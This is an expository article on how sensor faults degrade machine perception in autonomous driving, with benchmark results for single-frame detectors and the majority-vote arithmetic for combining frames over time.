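# Machine perception under sensor faults, and when combining evidence over time restores it

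## Frames, windows and sensor faults

Machine perception converts sensor readings into estimates of the surrounding world, such as where the road runs, how fast a machine is turning or whether a person has fallen. Most current systems use models that learned this conversion from recorded examples. The readings can be faulty when a lens cracks, a connector works loose, a clock slips or software drops data. One natural remedy is to use more than one reading. If one of a camera's ten images is bad, the other nine still hold evidence about the road. A model that combines all ten may then give the right answer where a model that uses only the latest image would not, though this depends heavily on the fault.

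### From sensor to estimate

A car might have to decide, ten times a second, whether there is a vehicle ahead. In its camera, light passes through a lens and a colour filter to an image sensor, which turns it into electrical signals, and an image signal processor turns the signals into a picture. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of a LiDAR, or laser scanner: an emitter sends out pulses, a scanner steers them, a receiver catches the reflections and a processing unit computes distances from the time each pulse took to return. Driver software passes the result to the perception model, which produces an estimate (for example, a vehicle 40 metres ahead, with probability 0.9). A planner uses the estimate to decide whether to brake.

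A frame is one reading of a sensor at one moment, such as one image or one complete laser scan. Ten frames a second is a realistic rate. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a survey of faults in outward-facing sensors, uses the Boreas driving dataset, in which the camera and laser scanner each record ten frames a second and the radar records four.

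Perception models differ in how many frames stand behind each estimate. Write y(t) for the frame that arrives at time t and e(t) for the estimate at that time. A single-frame model computes

e(t) = f(y(t)).

If frame 57 comes out black, the estimate at frame 57 is probably wrong and the estimate at frame 58 is untouched.

A model with a sliding window uses the last W frames:

e(t) = f(y(t − W + 1), …, y(t)).

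With W = 10, the car's model always uses the last second of driving. The window moves forward one frame at a time, so successive windows share nine of their ten frames. The black frame therefore makes up a tenth of the input for ten estimates in a row, then drops out.

A model with a recurrent memory keeps no list of past frames. It keeps a set of numbers, h(t), and updates them with each arrival:

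h(t) = g(h(t − 1), y(t)), and e(t) = f(h(t)).

These equations don't determine how long the black frame's effect lasts. It may vanish after two frames or persist for minutes, depending on what the update rule g learned in training.

Windowed and recurrent models are both multi-frame models, but you cannot tell which kind a model is from the name of its network. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests models that estimate a quantity nobody measures directly, such as the temperature of a tyre, from a window of other sensor channels. One model is a recurrent network, and another is a set of decision trees that receives the same window flattened into a single row of numbers. Both are windowed models, because each estimate depends only on the window. In driving, people commonly make the reverse mistake of taking a multi-frame system for a single-frame one. Many cars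 run a single-frame detector and pass its output to a tracker, a program that links detections from one frame to the next, which makes the whole system multi-frame even though its neural network is not.

### What counts as a sensor fault

Let x(t) be the frame that a healthy sensor of the same type, in the same position, would have delivered. A sensor fault is a difference between y(t) and x(t) beyond the sensor's normal noise and tolerance. Corruption is a broader term that covers any altered input that reaches a model, whether the cause is a fault, the weather or an experimenter who degrades clean recordings by set amounts.

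The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 divides faults from their effects slightly differently. As Possenti and colleagues summarise it, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. A crack in a camera lens would be a fault, and the streaks in the picture would be an error. If the camera then no longer does its job, that is a failure. The difference between y(t) and x(t) is therefore an error. This difference is what matters for the study of perception, because two defects that produce the same frames pose the same problem to the model. The fault-injection toolkit of Possenti and colleagues likewise focuses on symptoms. Its 94 routines reproduce them in images, laser scans and radar frames without simulating the underlying physics, and a single laser-scan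 routine covers rain, fog and airborne debris.

The comparison with a healthy sensor separates sensor faults from several neighbours that also produce wrong estimates.

In fog, a camera delivers a grey image because the fog hides the scene. The camera itself is working, so y(t) equals x(t). Replacing the camera would fix a fault but would not help with fog. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both, as does much of the perception literature, though they note that a different standard, ISO 21448, treats weather as a limit on performance. Anyone comparing experiments has to check which meaning applies in each.

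An unfamiliar scene can cause perception to fail even when the sensor works properly. A camera can capture a sharp, accurate image of a lorry on its side in bright sunshine, and if the car's model misses the lorry, the problem is in what the model learned. Tian and colleagues complain that most testing of driving systems looks for rare traffic situations like this and neglects the sensors.

When the computing hardware is at fault, the frame is correct, but an error such as a flipped bit in the processor corrupts the calculations that follow. "Fault injection" can refer to introducing sensor faults or hardware faults. AVFI, one of the tools in the survey by Possenti and colleagues, injects faults into sensor inputs, neural networks and hardware components.

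An attacker chooses a change because it makes a particular model fail. The change may be in the scene, such as a printed pattern on the back of a van that a working camera records accurately, or in the data on its way to the model. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks from its scored faults because they depend on the model's objective, whereas a worn sensor fails in the same way whichever model uses its data. It also excludes changes in the observed process, since sensors that report a change in a wind turbine's behaviour, for example, are working correctly.

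In an experiment x(t) is known, because the experimenter starts from a clean recording. Windmann and colleagues feed a model the clean and the corrupted history and score both outputs against the same true outcome, so any extra error comes from the injected fault. Tian and colleagues make a similar comparison for a whole driving system in simulation. They run each traffic scenario with and without the fault, and count a collision or a blocked road only if the fault-free run was safe. In the field x(t) is unknown, which causes most of the practical difficulty of sensor faults.

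### Form

The form of a fault is the rule that turns the healthy reading x(t) into the received reading y(t). x(t) may be a single number, such as a distance, or a whole image, in which case the rule acts on every pixel.

| Form | Reading that arrives | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | y(t) = x(t) + n(t), with n(t) random and new at each moment | Heavy grain in the image |
| Constant offset | y(t) = x(t) + b | Every distance reads 2 metres too long |
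| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + d(t − τ), with d growing from the onset τ | Distances creep upward as the scanner warms |
| Scaling | y(t) = a · x(t) | Every distance reads 5% too short |
| Stuck value | y(t) = s from the onset τ onward, often with s = x(τ) | The image freezes |
| Blank output | y(t) = 0 | A black image, or a scan without points |
| Missing samples | y(t) = ∅ (no value at all) | No frame arrives |
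| Delay | y(t) = x(t − δ) | The image is half a second old |
| Misalignment | y(t) = R · x(t) + c, with R a rotation and c a shift of every measured point | A knocked scanner puts the vehicle in the next lane |

Some familiar faults are variants of these. A spike is an offset that lasts for one sample. Saturation is a stuck value at the sensor's upper limit that occurs only while the true value exceeds that limit.

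*Fault Matters* (2019), a paper on networks of small connected sensors, combines noise, offset and scaling in one expression, α + βx + η, where x is the true value, α the offset, β the scaling (or gain) and η the noise. The expression also covers drift if α and β change over time. Under these four faults, and under misalignment, the reading still depends on the present scene, so anyone who knows the parameters can in principle correct it. However, a frozen or late frame holds evidence about the past but none about the present, and a blank or missing frame holds no evidence about either. Correcting such a frame alone cannot reveal whether there is a vehicle ahead now, so the answer has to come from other frames or other sensors.

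Papers agree less on the names of these faults than on their formulas. Windmann and colleagues use "Drift" for a constant offset over the whole window. Brandt and colleagues call that "bias" and keep "drift" for an error that grows across the window, although Brandt and Windmann co-wrote both papers. The two usages overlap in practice, because a slow drift is practically constant within a short window. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019), a survey that defines drift as change over time in a sensor's gain and offset, gives the example of electrochemical sensors whose gain drifts by at most 5% a year. Over a one-second window, that is less than two parts in a billion. The drift can't be detected within such a window, and the model receives only a fixed error that has built up over months. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural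 Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates faulty accelerometers on structures, also notes that an offset can be left over from drift in earlier recordings.

"Stuck" also has two meanings. In Windmann and colleagues' benchmark, a stuck channel repeats its last valid reading, which still looks reasonable. Brandt and colleagues' "hard fault" replaces the whole channel with a fixed level, up to three standard deviations from the channel's average. The definition in *Tureis* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance in smart homes, covers both, since the fixed value may lie inside or outside the expected range. A value far outside that range distorts the input more, but a simple range check can catch it.

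The harm from a delay depends on how fast the scene changes. Possenti and colleagues delivered camera images one, two, four or eight frames late, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. If the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second, an eight-frame delay makes that vehicle appear 8 metres farther away than it is. In a slow scene the same fault can be harmless. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tested a simulated robot arm by giving its planner an old snapshot of the table instead of the current one. The delays were meant to reach 1.5 seconds, but the stored history covered only half a second, so every delay was half a second. In that time the block settled by 2.5 centimetres, an error within the grip's tolerance.

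### Duration

Engineers usually classify a fault's duration by what happens to the component. A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs or restarts something, while a transient fault passes on its own. CCAM Taxonomy's *Fault* (2025), a glossary entry for automated driving based on ISO 26262, describes an intermittent fault as one that occurs from time to time and disappears again, for instance because a part is close to breaking down.

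For a model that combines frames, it is useful to classify faults by their duration relative to the model's window. A fault is transient if it passes within a few frames, intermittent if it comes and goes, and persistent if it lasts at least as long as the window. The same fault can therefore fall into different classes for different models. A one-second camera freeze is persistent for the car's model because it fills the ten-frame window, but it is a brief interruption for a model with a ten-second window. The forecasting models of Windmann and colleagues use 96 hourly readings, so a two-day outage affects only half of their input. A freeze of seven frames in a ten-frame window falls between transient and persistent, and in that case the share of bad frames is more informative than a class name.

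Every permanent fault affects only a minority of the frames in a window at first, and all of them later. When a stone cracks the car's lens, for example, the damage is permanent at once, but each of the next nine windows still contains at least one clean frame.

Experiments cover faults of different durations. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues schedules faults in bursts (unbroken runs of faulty frames) and can let some of them grow from mild to extreme. In *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring*, a spike lasts one recording, as when a cable comes loose and reconnects at once, and every other fault lasts 5 to 25 recordings. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) covers only permanent faults, on the ground that a continuous fault leaves a pattern that a model can learn over time. A long fault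 therefore gives a fault detector more evidence, but it also takes away the clean frames that a window needs.

### Marked and unmarked faults

A fault is marked if the system flags the bad frame to the model, for example with an entry that records the frame as missing. If the fault is unmarked, the model receives the bad frame as it would any other.

Two common classifications are similar to this distinction but not the same. *Tureis* separates fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, from faults that leave it running with incorrect data. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) sorts the failures of each camera component by their result: overheating gives no image, whereas a dirty lens or a dead pixel gives an altered one. Whether a dead sensor is a marked or an unmarked fault depends on the software between the sensor and the model, which determines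 what replaces the missing data. In the toolkit of Possenti and colleagues, a camera whose driver has crashed keeps delivering its last healthy frame, and a crashed laser scanner delivers a scan with no points. Windmann and colleagues fill gaps with the last valid value, which they describe as common practice in live systems, without indicating this to the model. They point out that a mask, a parallel list of which values are real, would expose such gaps. A stuck sensor, however, keeps reporting plausible values, so a separate detector would have to flag it first.

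If the car's black or empty frame is flagged, a windowed model can leave it out and use the nine others, and a single-frame model can output "unknown". Without the flag, a laser scan with no points shows no vehicle, so the model may well report a clear road. A frozen image is worse in one respect, because it shows a normal road with a vehicle where it was when the freeze began. Checks on timestamps and frame order, which Possenti and colleagues recommend for faults in sensor software, can flag some of these cases, provided that the sensor's driver software does not put a new timestamp on the old image.

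### Hard cases

Real faults do not always fit one cell of this scheme, and a few of them show where it needs care.

A spot of mud on the lens comes from outside the sensor. Tian and colleagues call it a passive fault, Possenti and colleagues list it as environmental, and both group it with the effects of weather. It is a sensor fault by the comparison with a healthy sensor, since a clean camera in the same place would have shown the road. The mud causes a persistent stuck value over part of the image, and normally nothing flags it. The spot stays fixed relative to the lens, so a car crossing the road passes behind it and comes out again. The fault is transient for that car, because other frames in the window show what this one hides. A car that stays at a constant distance straight ahead can remain behind the spot in every frame, which makes the fault persistent for that car.

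Rain splits in two. Drops in the air between the cars are weather, and drops on the lens are a fault. Tian and colleagues model the second sort pixel by pixel, roughly as

y = (1 − L) · x + L · (k · x + (1 − k) · n),

where L is 1 under a streak of water and 0 elsewhere, k is the transparency of the water and n is random distortion. With mud, L would stay the same in every frame and k would be close to zero. With rain, L changes as drops land and run off. The shower may last an hour while any one pixel is under water for a tenth of a second, so the duration that matters is that of the error at a given place in the image and not that of its cause. How quickly L changes is therefore an important assumption in any experiment. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues draws a new random pattern for every frame when it treats a fault as inherently transient, and keeps one pattern throughout a burst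 for cracks and deposits. Real drops can fall in between. A drop that clings to the lens for two seconds outlasts the car's whole window, and an experiment that redraws the drops ten times a second would make combining frames look better than it is.

A fault's form and marking have to be judged at the input of the model, because driver software can change both. Suppose the camera misses its deadline and the driver fills the gap with zeros. The missing sample then reaches the model as an unmarked blank frame, because the driver discarded the information that the frame was missing. If the programmer had chosen to repeat the last image, the model would have received a stuck value, and if the driver had added a flag, a marked gap. A black image in daylight is easy to recognise, but many systems first rescale each channel so that its average is zero, as Brandt and colleagues do with all their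 data. If the gap is filled after that step, the zeros match the channel's average and are hard to notice.

Faults can also combine. A crack in the lens lets in moisture, which adds a pattern that changes with the condensation to the fixed pattern of the crack. Most experiments avoid such mixtures. Possenti and colleagues inject at most one fault into a frame, though it may be a compound fault such as a cracked and misted lens. Brandt and colleagues disturb one channel at a time. Tian and colleagues allow a pair of faults if one cause explains both, as when strong light overexposes the camera and overwhelms the laser scanner's detectors. Shared causes matter because they can disable the sensor that would otherwise have compensated for the faulty one. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a weak battery disturbed every temperature channel at once.

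## How far single-frame perception falls when its input is corrupted

A single-frame model uses only the current frame, so any corruption in that frame directly affects its estimate. Most of what researchers know about the size of this effect comes from experiments in which they deliberately corrupt good recordings.

### How an injection experiment works

In an injection experiment, researchers score a trained model on clean recordings and again on corrupted copies. The labels people made for the clean recordings, such as a box around every vehicle, still apply to the copies because corruption such as blur doesn't change where the vehicles are. Repeating the test at several severities, such as blurs of different widths, shows how quickly the score falls as the corruption gets worse.

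Because the labels stay unchanged when the input is corrupted, a model's score does not separate misses caused by missing information from misses caused by weaknesses in the model. If the corruption blacks out the only camera facing a van, the van remains in the labels, and the model is scored a miss for a vehicle that appears nowhere in its input. If the image is only blurred, a person could often still point to the van, so missing it is a weakness of the model. Better training may fix that weakness, but missing information has to come from another sensor or another moment.

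The design goes back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with 15 corruptions applied at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on those corruptions because the test is meant to measure how models perform on corruptions they have not seen in training.

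### RoboBEV's corruptions and measures

*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tests driving models on a corrupted version of the validation set of nuScenes, a public dataset recorded by a car with six cameras and a laser scanner. The same group's longer version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), extends the tests to 33 models. These models turn the six camera images into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, an internal map of the scene from above, and most use this map to draw three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects.

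RoboBEV has eight corruptions. Bright, Dark, Fog and Snow simulate lighting and weather, Motion Blur simulates fast movement, and Color Quant reduces the number of colour levels. Camera Crash removes the images from a fixed set of cameras for the whole sequence. Frame Lost randomly selects which images to remove at each moment, with the same probability for every camera. Only these last two are clearly sensor faults when judged by comparison with a healthy sensor.

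Each corruption has an easy, a moderate and a hard level. In Camera Crash, two, four or five of the six cameras are missing, and in Frame Lost, each image has a 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6 probability of being dropped. This produces 24 corrupted copies of a set of 36,114 images. Xie and colleagues chose the levels to avoid reducing performance to nothing, since a test that every model fails cannot be used to rank them. The size of the measured losses therefore depends partly on that choice, and the figures are better for comparing models or corruptions than for predicting the effect of a given snowfall.

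The main score is the nuScenes detection score, NDS, which runs from 0 to 1:

NDS = (1/10) · [5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))].

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how many objects the detector finds and how few false alarms it raises. The sum covers errors in position, size, direction, speed and attributes (such as whether a car is parked), but only for objects the detector has found. A detector that misses most of the traffic can therefore still earn a fair number of points for the few objects it finds.

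Two further measures compare clean and corrupted scores. The resilience rate for corruption i is the average score over the three severities l, divided by the clean score of the same model:

RR(i) = [NDS(i,1) + NDS(i,2) + NDS(i,3)] / (3 · NDS(clean)).

The corruption error compares what is missing from a perfect score with what is missing for a baseline detector, DETR3D:

CE(i) = Σ [1 − NDS(i,l)] / Σ [1 − NDS(i,l) of DETR3D].

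A corruption error below 100% means that the model did better than DETR3D on the same corrupted images. Corruption error and resilience rate can rank detectors differently. A small single-frame variant of the detector BEVFormer has the highest average resilience rate of any detector, 77%, but its corruption error is 114%. Its clean score is only 0.262, so its score could not fall far. Under corruption it averages about 0.20, compared with 0.30 for DETR3D.

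### How much single-frame detectors lose

DETR3D places candidate points in three-dimensional space and gathers the image features at each point from the six current images. It scores 0.4224 on clean data. The following resilience rates for DETR3D and three other single-frame detectors come from the longer version by Xie and colleagues.

| | DETR3D | PolarFormer | PETR | BEVDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
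| Clean NDS | 0.422 | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.377 |
| Bright | 95% | 94% | 85% | 68% |
| Fog | 93% | 93% | 81% | 65% |
| Color Quant | 75% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Camera Crash | 68% | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Dark | 66% | 56% | 51% | 29% |
| Motion Blur | 63% | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| Frame Lost | 62% | 61% | 61% | 51% |
| Snow | 45% | 50% | 58% | 17% |

DETR3D keeps 68% of its NDS under Camera Crash, which removes an average of 61% of the images across the three levels. This figure overstates how well the detector copes, because half of NDS depends only on the objects it still finds. Under Frame Lost, which removes the same share of images on average, DETR3D keeps 62%. A single-frame detector has no access to the timing of the losses, so timing cannot explain the six-point difference. One possible cause is that Frame Lost sometimes removes all six images at once, about a third of the time at the hard level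 ((5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33), whereas Camera Crash always leaves at least one camera. Comparisons of lasting and intermittent faults that use these two corruptions need to account for this difference.

The drop in performance does not track how much a corruption changes the pixel values. Xie and colleagues compared the distribution of pixel values in 300 images before and after each corruption. Motion Blur shifted the distribution least, yet DETR3D lost 37% of its score under it. Bright shifted the distribution much more, but DETR3D lost only 5%. The distribution records how many pixels have each value, not where they are. Brightening a picture changes nearly every pixel but leaves the edge of a van in place, while blur smears the edge over neighbouring pixels and hardly changes the overall mix of light and dark. A monitor that tracked only the pixel distribution could therefore miss a damaging blur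 and raise false alarms about glare.

A more specific cause of BEVDet's collapse in Snow and Dark is its reliance on estimated depth. It estimates a depth for every pixel and uses it to place image features on the overhead map, so a wrong depth puts features in the wrong place. DETR3D has no such step. Xie and colleagues found that BEVDepth, a close relative of BEVDet, made its largest depth errors under Snow and Dark, the corruptions that also lowered its score most. But BEVDet also uses smaller images than DETR3D and lacks its pre-training, so depth is probably not the whole explanation. Losses are similar in size on other tasks. A model that marks vehicles on an overhead map fell from an IoU (the overlap of predicted and true areas divided by their union) of 0.348 to 0.170 under Frame Lost and 0.177 in Snow.

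Accuracy can vary widely with the severity of a corruption, which an average over severities doesn't show. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested DETR3D at five severities of simulated weather. Its mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 34.3 on clean data. In fog it declined gradually, from 31.0 at the mildest level to 17.1 at the most severe. At night it fell from 21.5 to 2.0. In snow it was already down to 11.4 at the mildest level, and it reached 0.0 at the fourth. Their corrupted dataset and RoboBEV's are both called nuScenes-C, but they contain different corruptions at different strengths.

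### When one of two sensors fails

Many driving systems fuse camera images with laser scans, partly so that one sensor can compensate if the other fails. In the detectors that Xie and colleagues tested, laser scans largely compensated for lost images, but images did not compensate for lost scans. When they set every camera pixel to zero, mAP fell from 0.685 to 0.625 in BEVFusion and from 0.645 to 0.576 in TransFusion. When they removed all the laser points, no model worked at all, so they tested the models with only the quarter of the scan in front of the car. mAP still fell by 89% in BEVFusion, to 0.079, and by 95% in TransFusion, to 0.034, and these percentages understate the effect of a complete laser failure. BEVFusion's NDS was still 0.334 in this condition, which shows that NDS can make a detector that misses nearly everything look better than it is.

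A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone reaches an mAP of 0.356. The fusion version scored less than a quarter of that, even though it had the same images plus a quarter of the laser scan. The images therefore held much more evidence than the fusion version used. Most of the loss comes from what the model learned to rely on, and should be repairable without more evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much detection accuracy can be recovered when a sensor fails. Without laser data, seven standard fusion detectors scored between 0.0 and 0.1 mAP out of 100. With all six cameras dark, they scored between 56 and 62. Retraining one of them with randomly dropped sensors raised its score without laser data to 12.1, but lowered its score on clean input from 66.9 to 56.1. Designs that preserve a usable camera path scored much higher without laser data, at 33 to 41. Zhang and colleagues'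 design, one of these, reached 32.8, almost the same as the 32.6 scored by a detector trained on cameras alone, so it recovered about as much as the images could provide.

All the models tested in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) lost much more accuracy from corrupted laser data than from corrupted images. *MambaFusion* (2026), which is trained with sensors dropped at random, scores 74.9 mAP on clean data and averages 68.5 across 20 corruptions, most of which degrade a sensor's data without removing it entirely.

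Which sensors a fusion system depends on varies with its design, though. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested seven older systems. All of them failed without laser data, and three also scored zero without images. One of the three uses boxes found in the image to choose which part of the laser scan to search, so it cannot choose a part when the camera is dark. Fusion can also fail when both sensors work properly but are misaligned. A calibration error of 2 degrees around one axis reduced the scores of most of the seven systems to zero, because the laser points then landed on the wrong parts of the image.

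*MSC-Bench*, by Hao, Liu and colleagues, added cases in which both sensors fail at once. Its resilience score uses the same formula as RoboBEV's resilience rate. CMT, the most robust of the six detectors tested, kept 72% of its score under Camera Crash and 65% when the scanner lost some of its beams. With both faults together it kept 48%, close to the 47% expected if the faults acted independently, which is the product of the two separate scores. The other five detectors kept only 30% to 42% under both faults, but each kept more than the product of its own separate scores. Joint failure was therefore severe, but no worse than the separate faults would predict. Models that map lanes and kerbs had more trouble with weather, and kept only 20% to 24% of their score in snow.

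Some of these numbers should be read with caution. Hao and colleagues call the effect of camera failure alone minimal, but their table shows that the detectors kept only 60% to 72% of their clean scores when cameras or camera frames were missing. BEVFusion's scores with a laser fault are the same to within 0.01 percentage points whether or not cameras also fail. Either the images contributed nothing once the laser data were bad, or the table includes the same runs more than once. Under Camera Crash, with the same numbers of missing cameras, BEVFusion kept 98% of its clean score in the tests of Xie and colleagues but 64% in those of Hao and colleagues. One possible reason is that the code for the two tests replaces missing images differently. Until this discrepancy is explained, comparisons within one benchmark are safer than comparisons between the two.

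### What training on corrupted data repairs

An obvious response to these losses is to train the model on corrupted images. Xie and colleagues did this with five detectors, using the corruptions from their own benchmark. The table gives NDS before and after this training for DETR3D and for BEVFormer, a multi-frame detector.

| | DETR3D | DETR3D, corrupted training | BEVFormer | BEVFormer, corrupted training |
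|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Motion Blur | 0.266 | 0.385 | 0.270 | 0.403 |
| Snow | 0.191 | 0.383 | 0.186 | 0.381 |
| Dark | 0.279 | 0.362 | 0.252 | 0.364 |
| Camera Crash | 0.286 | 0.296 | 0.315 | 0.327 |
| Frame Lost | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.307 |

The training roughly doubled the scores in Snow and recovered more than half of the loss from Motion Blur, without lowering scores on clean data except for PETR, which fell from 0.455 to 0.426. It did almost nothing for missing images, and DETR3D became slightly worse under Frame Lost. This fits the two kinds of miss described earlier. The model can learn to find the van in a blurred or snowy image because the van is still there, but no training can help it find the van in an image it never receives.

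A different training method, which first trains the model on input with parts hidden, raised PETR's score under Camera Crash from 0.235 to 0.276. Some of the loss from a dead camera evidently comes from the model handling the missing input poorly, which training can improve. The gain is still far smaller than the gains for blur or snow.

The large gains were measured on the same eight corruptions the models were trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which the benefit of training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. An engineer who can list the likely faults in advance may get gains like those in the table, but the table does not show whether they would extend to a fault missing from the list.

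### Whether synthetic corruption predicts real degradation

Xie and colleagues also trained on corrupted images to check their simulations. They reasoned that if synthetic darkness resembles real night, training on it should improve performance at night. They first trained FCOS3D, a single-image detector, only on daytime drives. It scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 on real night recordings. Adding synthetic corruption to its training raised the night score to 0.125.

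Xie and colleagues take this 46% improvement as validation, but the training closed only 13% of the gap between day and night. In the equivalent test from dry to rainy drives, training raised the score from 0.320 to 0.330, closing 15% of a much smaller gap. So the synthetic corruptions share something with real darkness and rain but miss most of what makes them hard. Night drives may also differ from day drives in traffic and location, which no image filter would imitate.

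A less demanding use of synthetic corruption is to rank models by robustness. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests this use for models that label every pixel of a street scene. It compares their scores on synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real photographs taken in adverse conditions, and finds that the two correlate across models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) breaks the comparison down by corruption and finds a strong correlation for snow but weak ones for brightness and fog. Even a strong correlation only means that models that do better in simulation tend to do better outdoors. Every model could still lose twice as much in real snow as in synthetic snow.

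Resemblance between simulated and real images is even weaker evidence that results will hold in real weather. Gao and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise real fog and rain, and the classifiers correctly identified at least 98% of the simulated fog and rain. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real weather photographs. *CrowdCC* notes that this checks appearance and does not show whether robustness rankings transfer to natural weather.

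All of these checks concern weather and light. There is much less data to check hardware faults against, because public driving datasets focus on weather and, as Possenti and colleagues point out, largely underrepresent hardware, calibration and software faults. But the simplest faults hardly need a physical model. If the car's software delivers an image of zeros when a camera dies, an experiment can reproduce that input exactly. I would therefore trust the Camera Crash figures more than the Snow figures as a description of the fault itself.

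### From a perception error to a driving error

A detector can miss a van in one frame without any consequence for the car. To find out when errors do have consequences, Tian and colleagues injected faults into Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system, which fuses cameras and a laser scanner. They ran 100 simulated traffic scenarios for each fault and counted those in which the fault led to a safety violation, a term that covers collisions and obstructed traffic but also speeding, running a red light and failing to arrive. Averages over ten repetitions include these:

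| Camera fault | Violations per 100 scenarios | Laser fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Rotated scanner | 95.0 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Shifted scanner | 90.6 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Crosstalk from other scanners | 78.6 |
| Dust on the lens | 1.8 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Rotated camera | 0.6 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |

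A search algorithm chose the fault settings in each scenario, such as the angle of the scanner, to bring the car closer to a collision and further from its normal path, so these counts are not everyday accident rates. The count for a broken lens means that the search found several harmful ways to break it in about 34 scenarios. Random settings produced clearly fewer violations. The number of violations also depends on the formula used for the fault. With the same scenarios and search, the image noise from the benchmark of Gao and colleagues caused 18.6 violations, and the noise model of Tian and colleagues caused 33.3.

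Such details cannot explain so large a difference between the two sensors. Rotating the camera is almost harmless, while rotating the laser scanner is almost always dangerous. Apollo takes the positions and distances of obstacles from the laser data, so rotating the scanner shifts where it perceives every obstacle, and the camera cannot correct the error. If only the camera rotates, Apollo can still locate the obstacles from the laser data.

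The harm a fault does also depends on the scene. Camera faults that destroyed edges and textures led to violations mainly when nearby objects changed their motion. A late or poor detection may do no harm if the van ahead keeps its speed, but it can cause a crash if the van brakes. A shift in white balance did harm only at traffic lights, where a reddish tint made Apollo mistake green for red and stop in the junction's traffic, and a yellowish one made it mistake yellow for green and drive on. Strong light, which affects both sensors at once, was especially harmful.

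In a complete system, one fault can also turn into another before the data reaches the model. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig that runs driving software on real computing hardware and delays the timestamps of sensor data. If the delay exceeds what the perception model tolerates, the frame counts as dropped.

Tian and colleagues then reproduced some of the simulated violations with a real car. They stuck paper over the lens, scattered confetti on it, turned and moved the scanner, and shone a bright torch at both sensors, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, they reproduced about 60% of the selected camera violations, about 80% of those from a moved scanner, and 92% of those from strong light. Every selected case had already failed in simulation, so the test shows how often simulated failures also happen with a real car, but it cannot reveal real failures that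 the simulation missed.

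## When errors cancel over time and when they do not

A detector that misses a van in one frame may find it in the next, a tenth of a second later. The case for multi-frame perception depends on three assumptions, and a sensor fault can violate any of them. Each frame must give the right answer more than half the time (competence). An error in one frame must not make an error in another more likely (independence). What the system estimates must stay the same while the frames arrive (constancy).

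### The majority vote

Suppose the question is whether there is a vehicle ahead, and the system adopts the answer that most of its last n frames support, with n odd to avoid ties. If each frame is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability of exactly k right answers is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of n. The vote is right when k is more than half of n. For five frames at 70% accuracy, that means adding the cases of three, four and five right answers:

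10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

Voting over five frames therefore raises the accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. At 40% accuracy per frame, the same sum gives 31.7%, so the vote is less accurate than a single frame.

| Frames in the vote | 40% per frame | 55% per frame | 70% per frame | 90% per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 57.5% | 78.4% | 97.2% |
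| 5 | 31.7% | 59.3% | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 63.3% | 92.2% | 99.97% |

To see why the dividing line is at one half, add two frames to a vote of n = 2m + 1. They change the result in only two situations. If the right answer was one vote short, two right frames rescue it, and if it led by one vote, two wrong frames overturn it. The difference between the two probabilities is

C(2m + 1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) · (2p − 1).

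Every factor is positive except possibly 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. For example, going from three frames to five at 70% accuracy adds 3 · 0.21² · 0.4, or 5.3 percentage points.

The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785 for jurors rather than frames. For sensor faults, the left-hand column of the table matters most. A fault that cuts per-frame accuracy from 70% to 40% lowers the accuracy of a single-frame model by 30 percentage points, but lowers that of a five-frame vote by 52. The reddish tint that made Apollo mistake green for red can push per-frame accuracy below chance. While the tint lasts, voting over more frames makes the mistake more likely.

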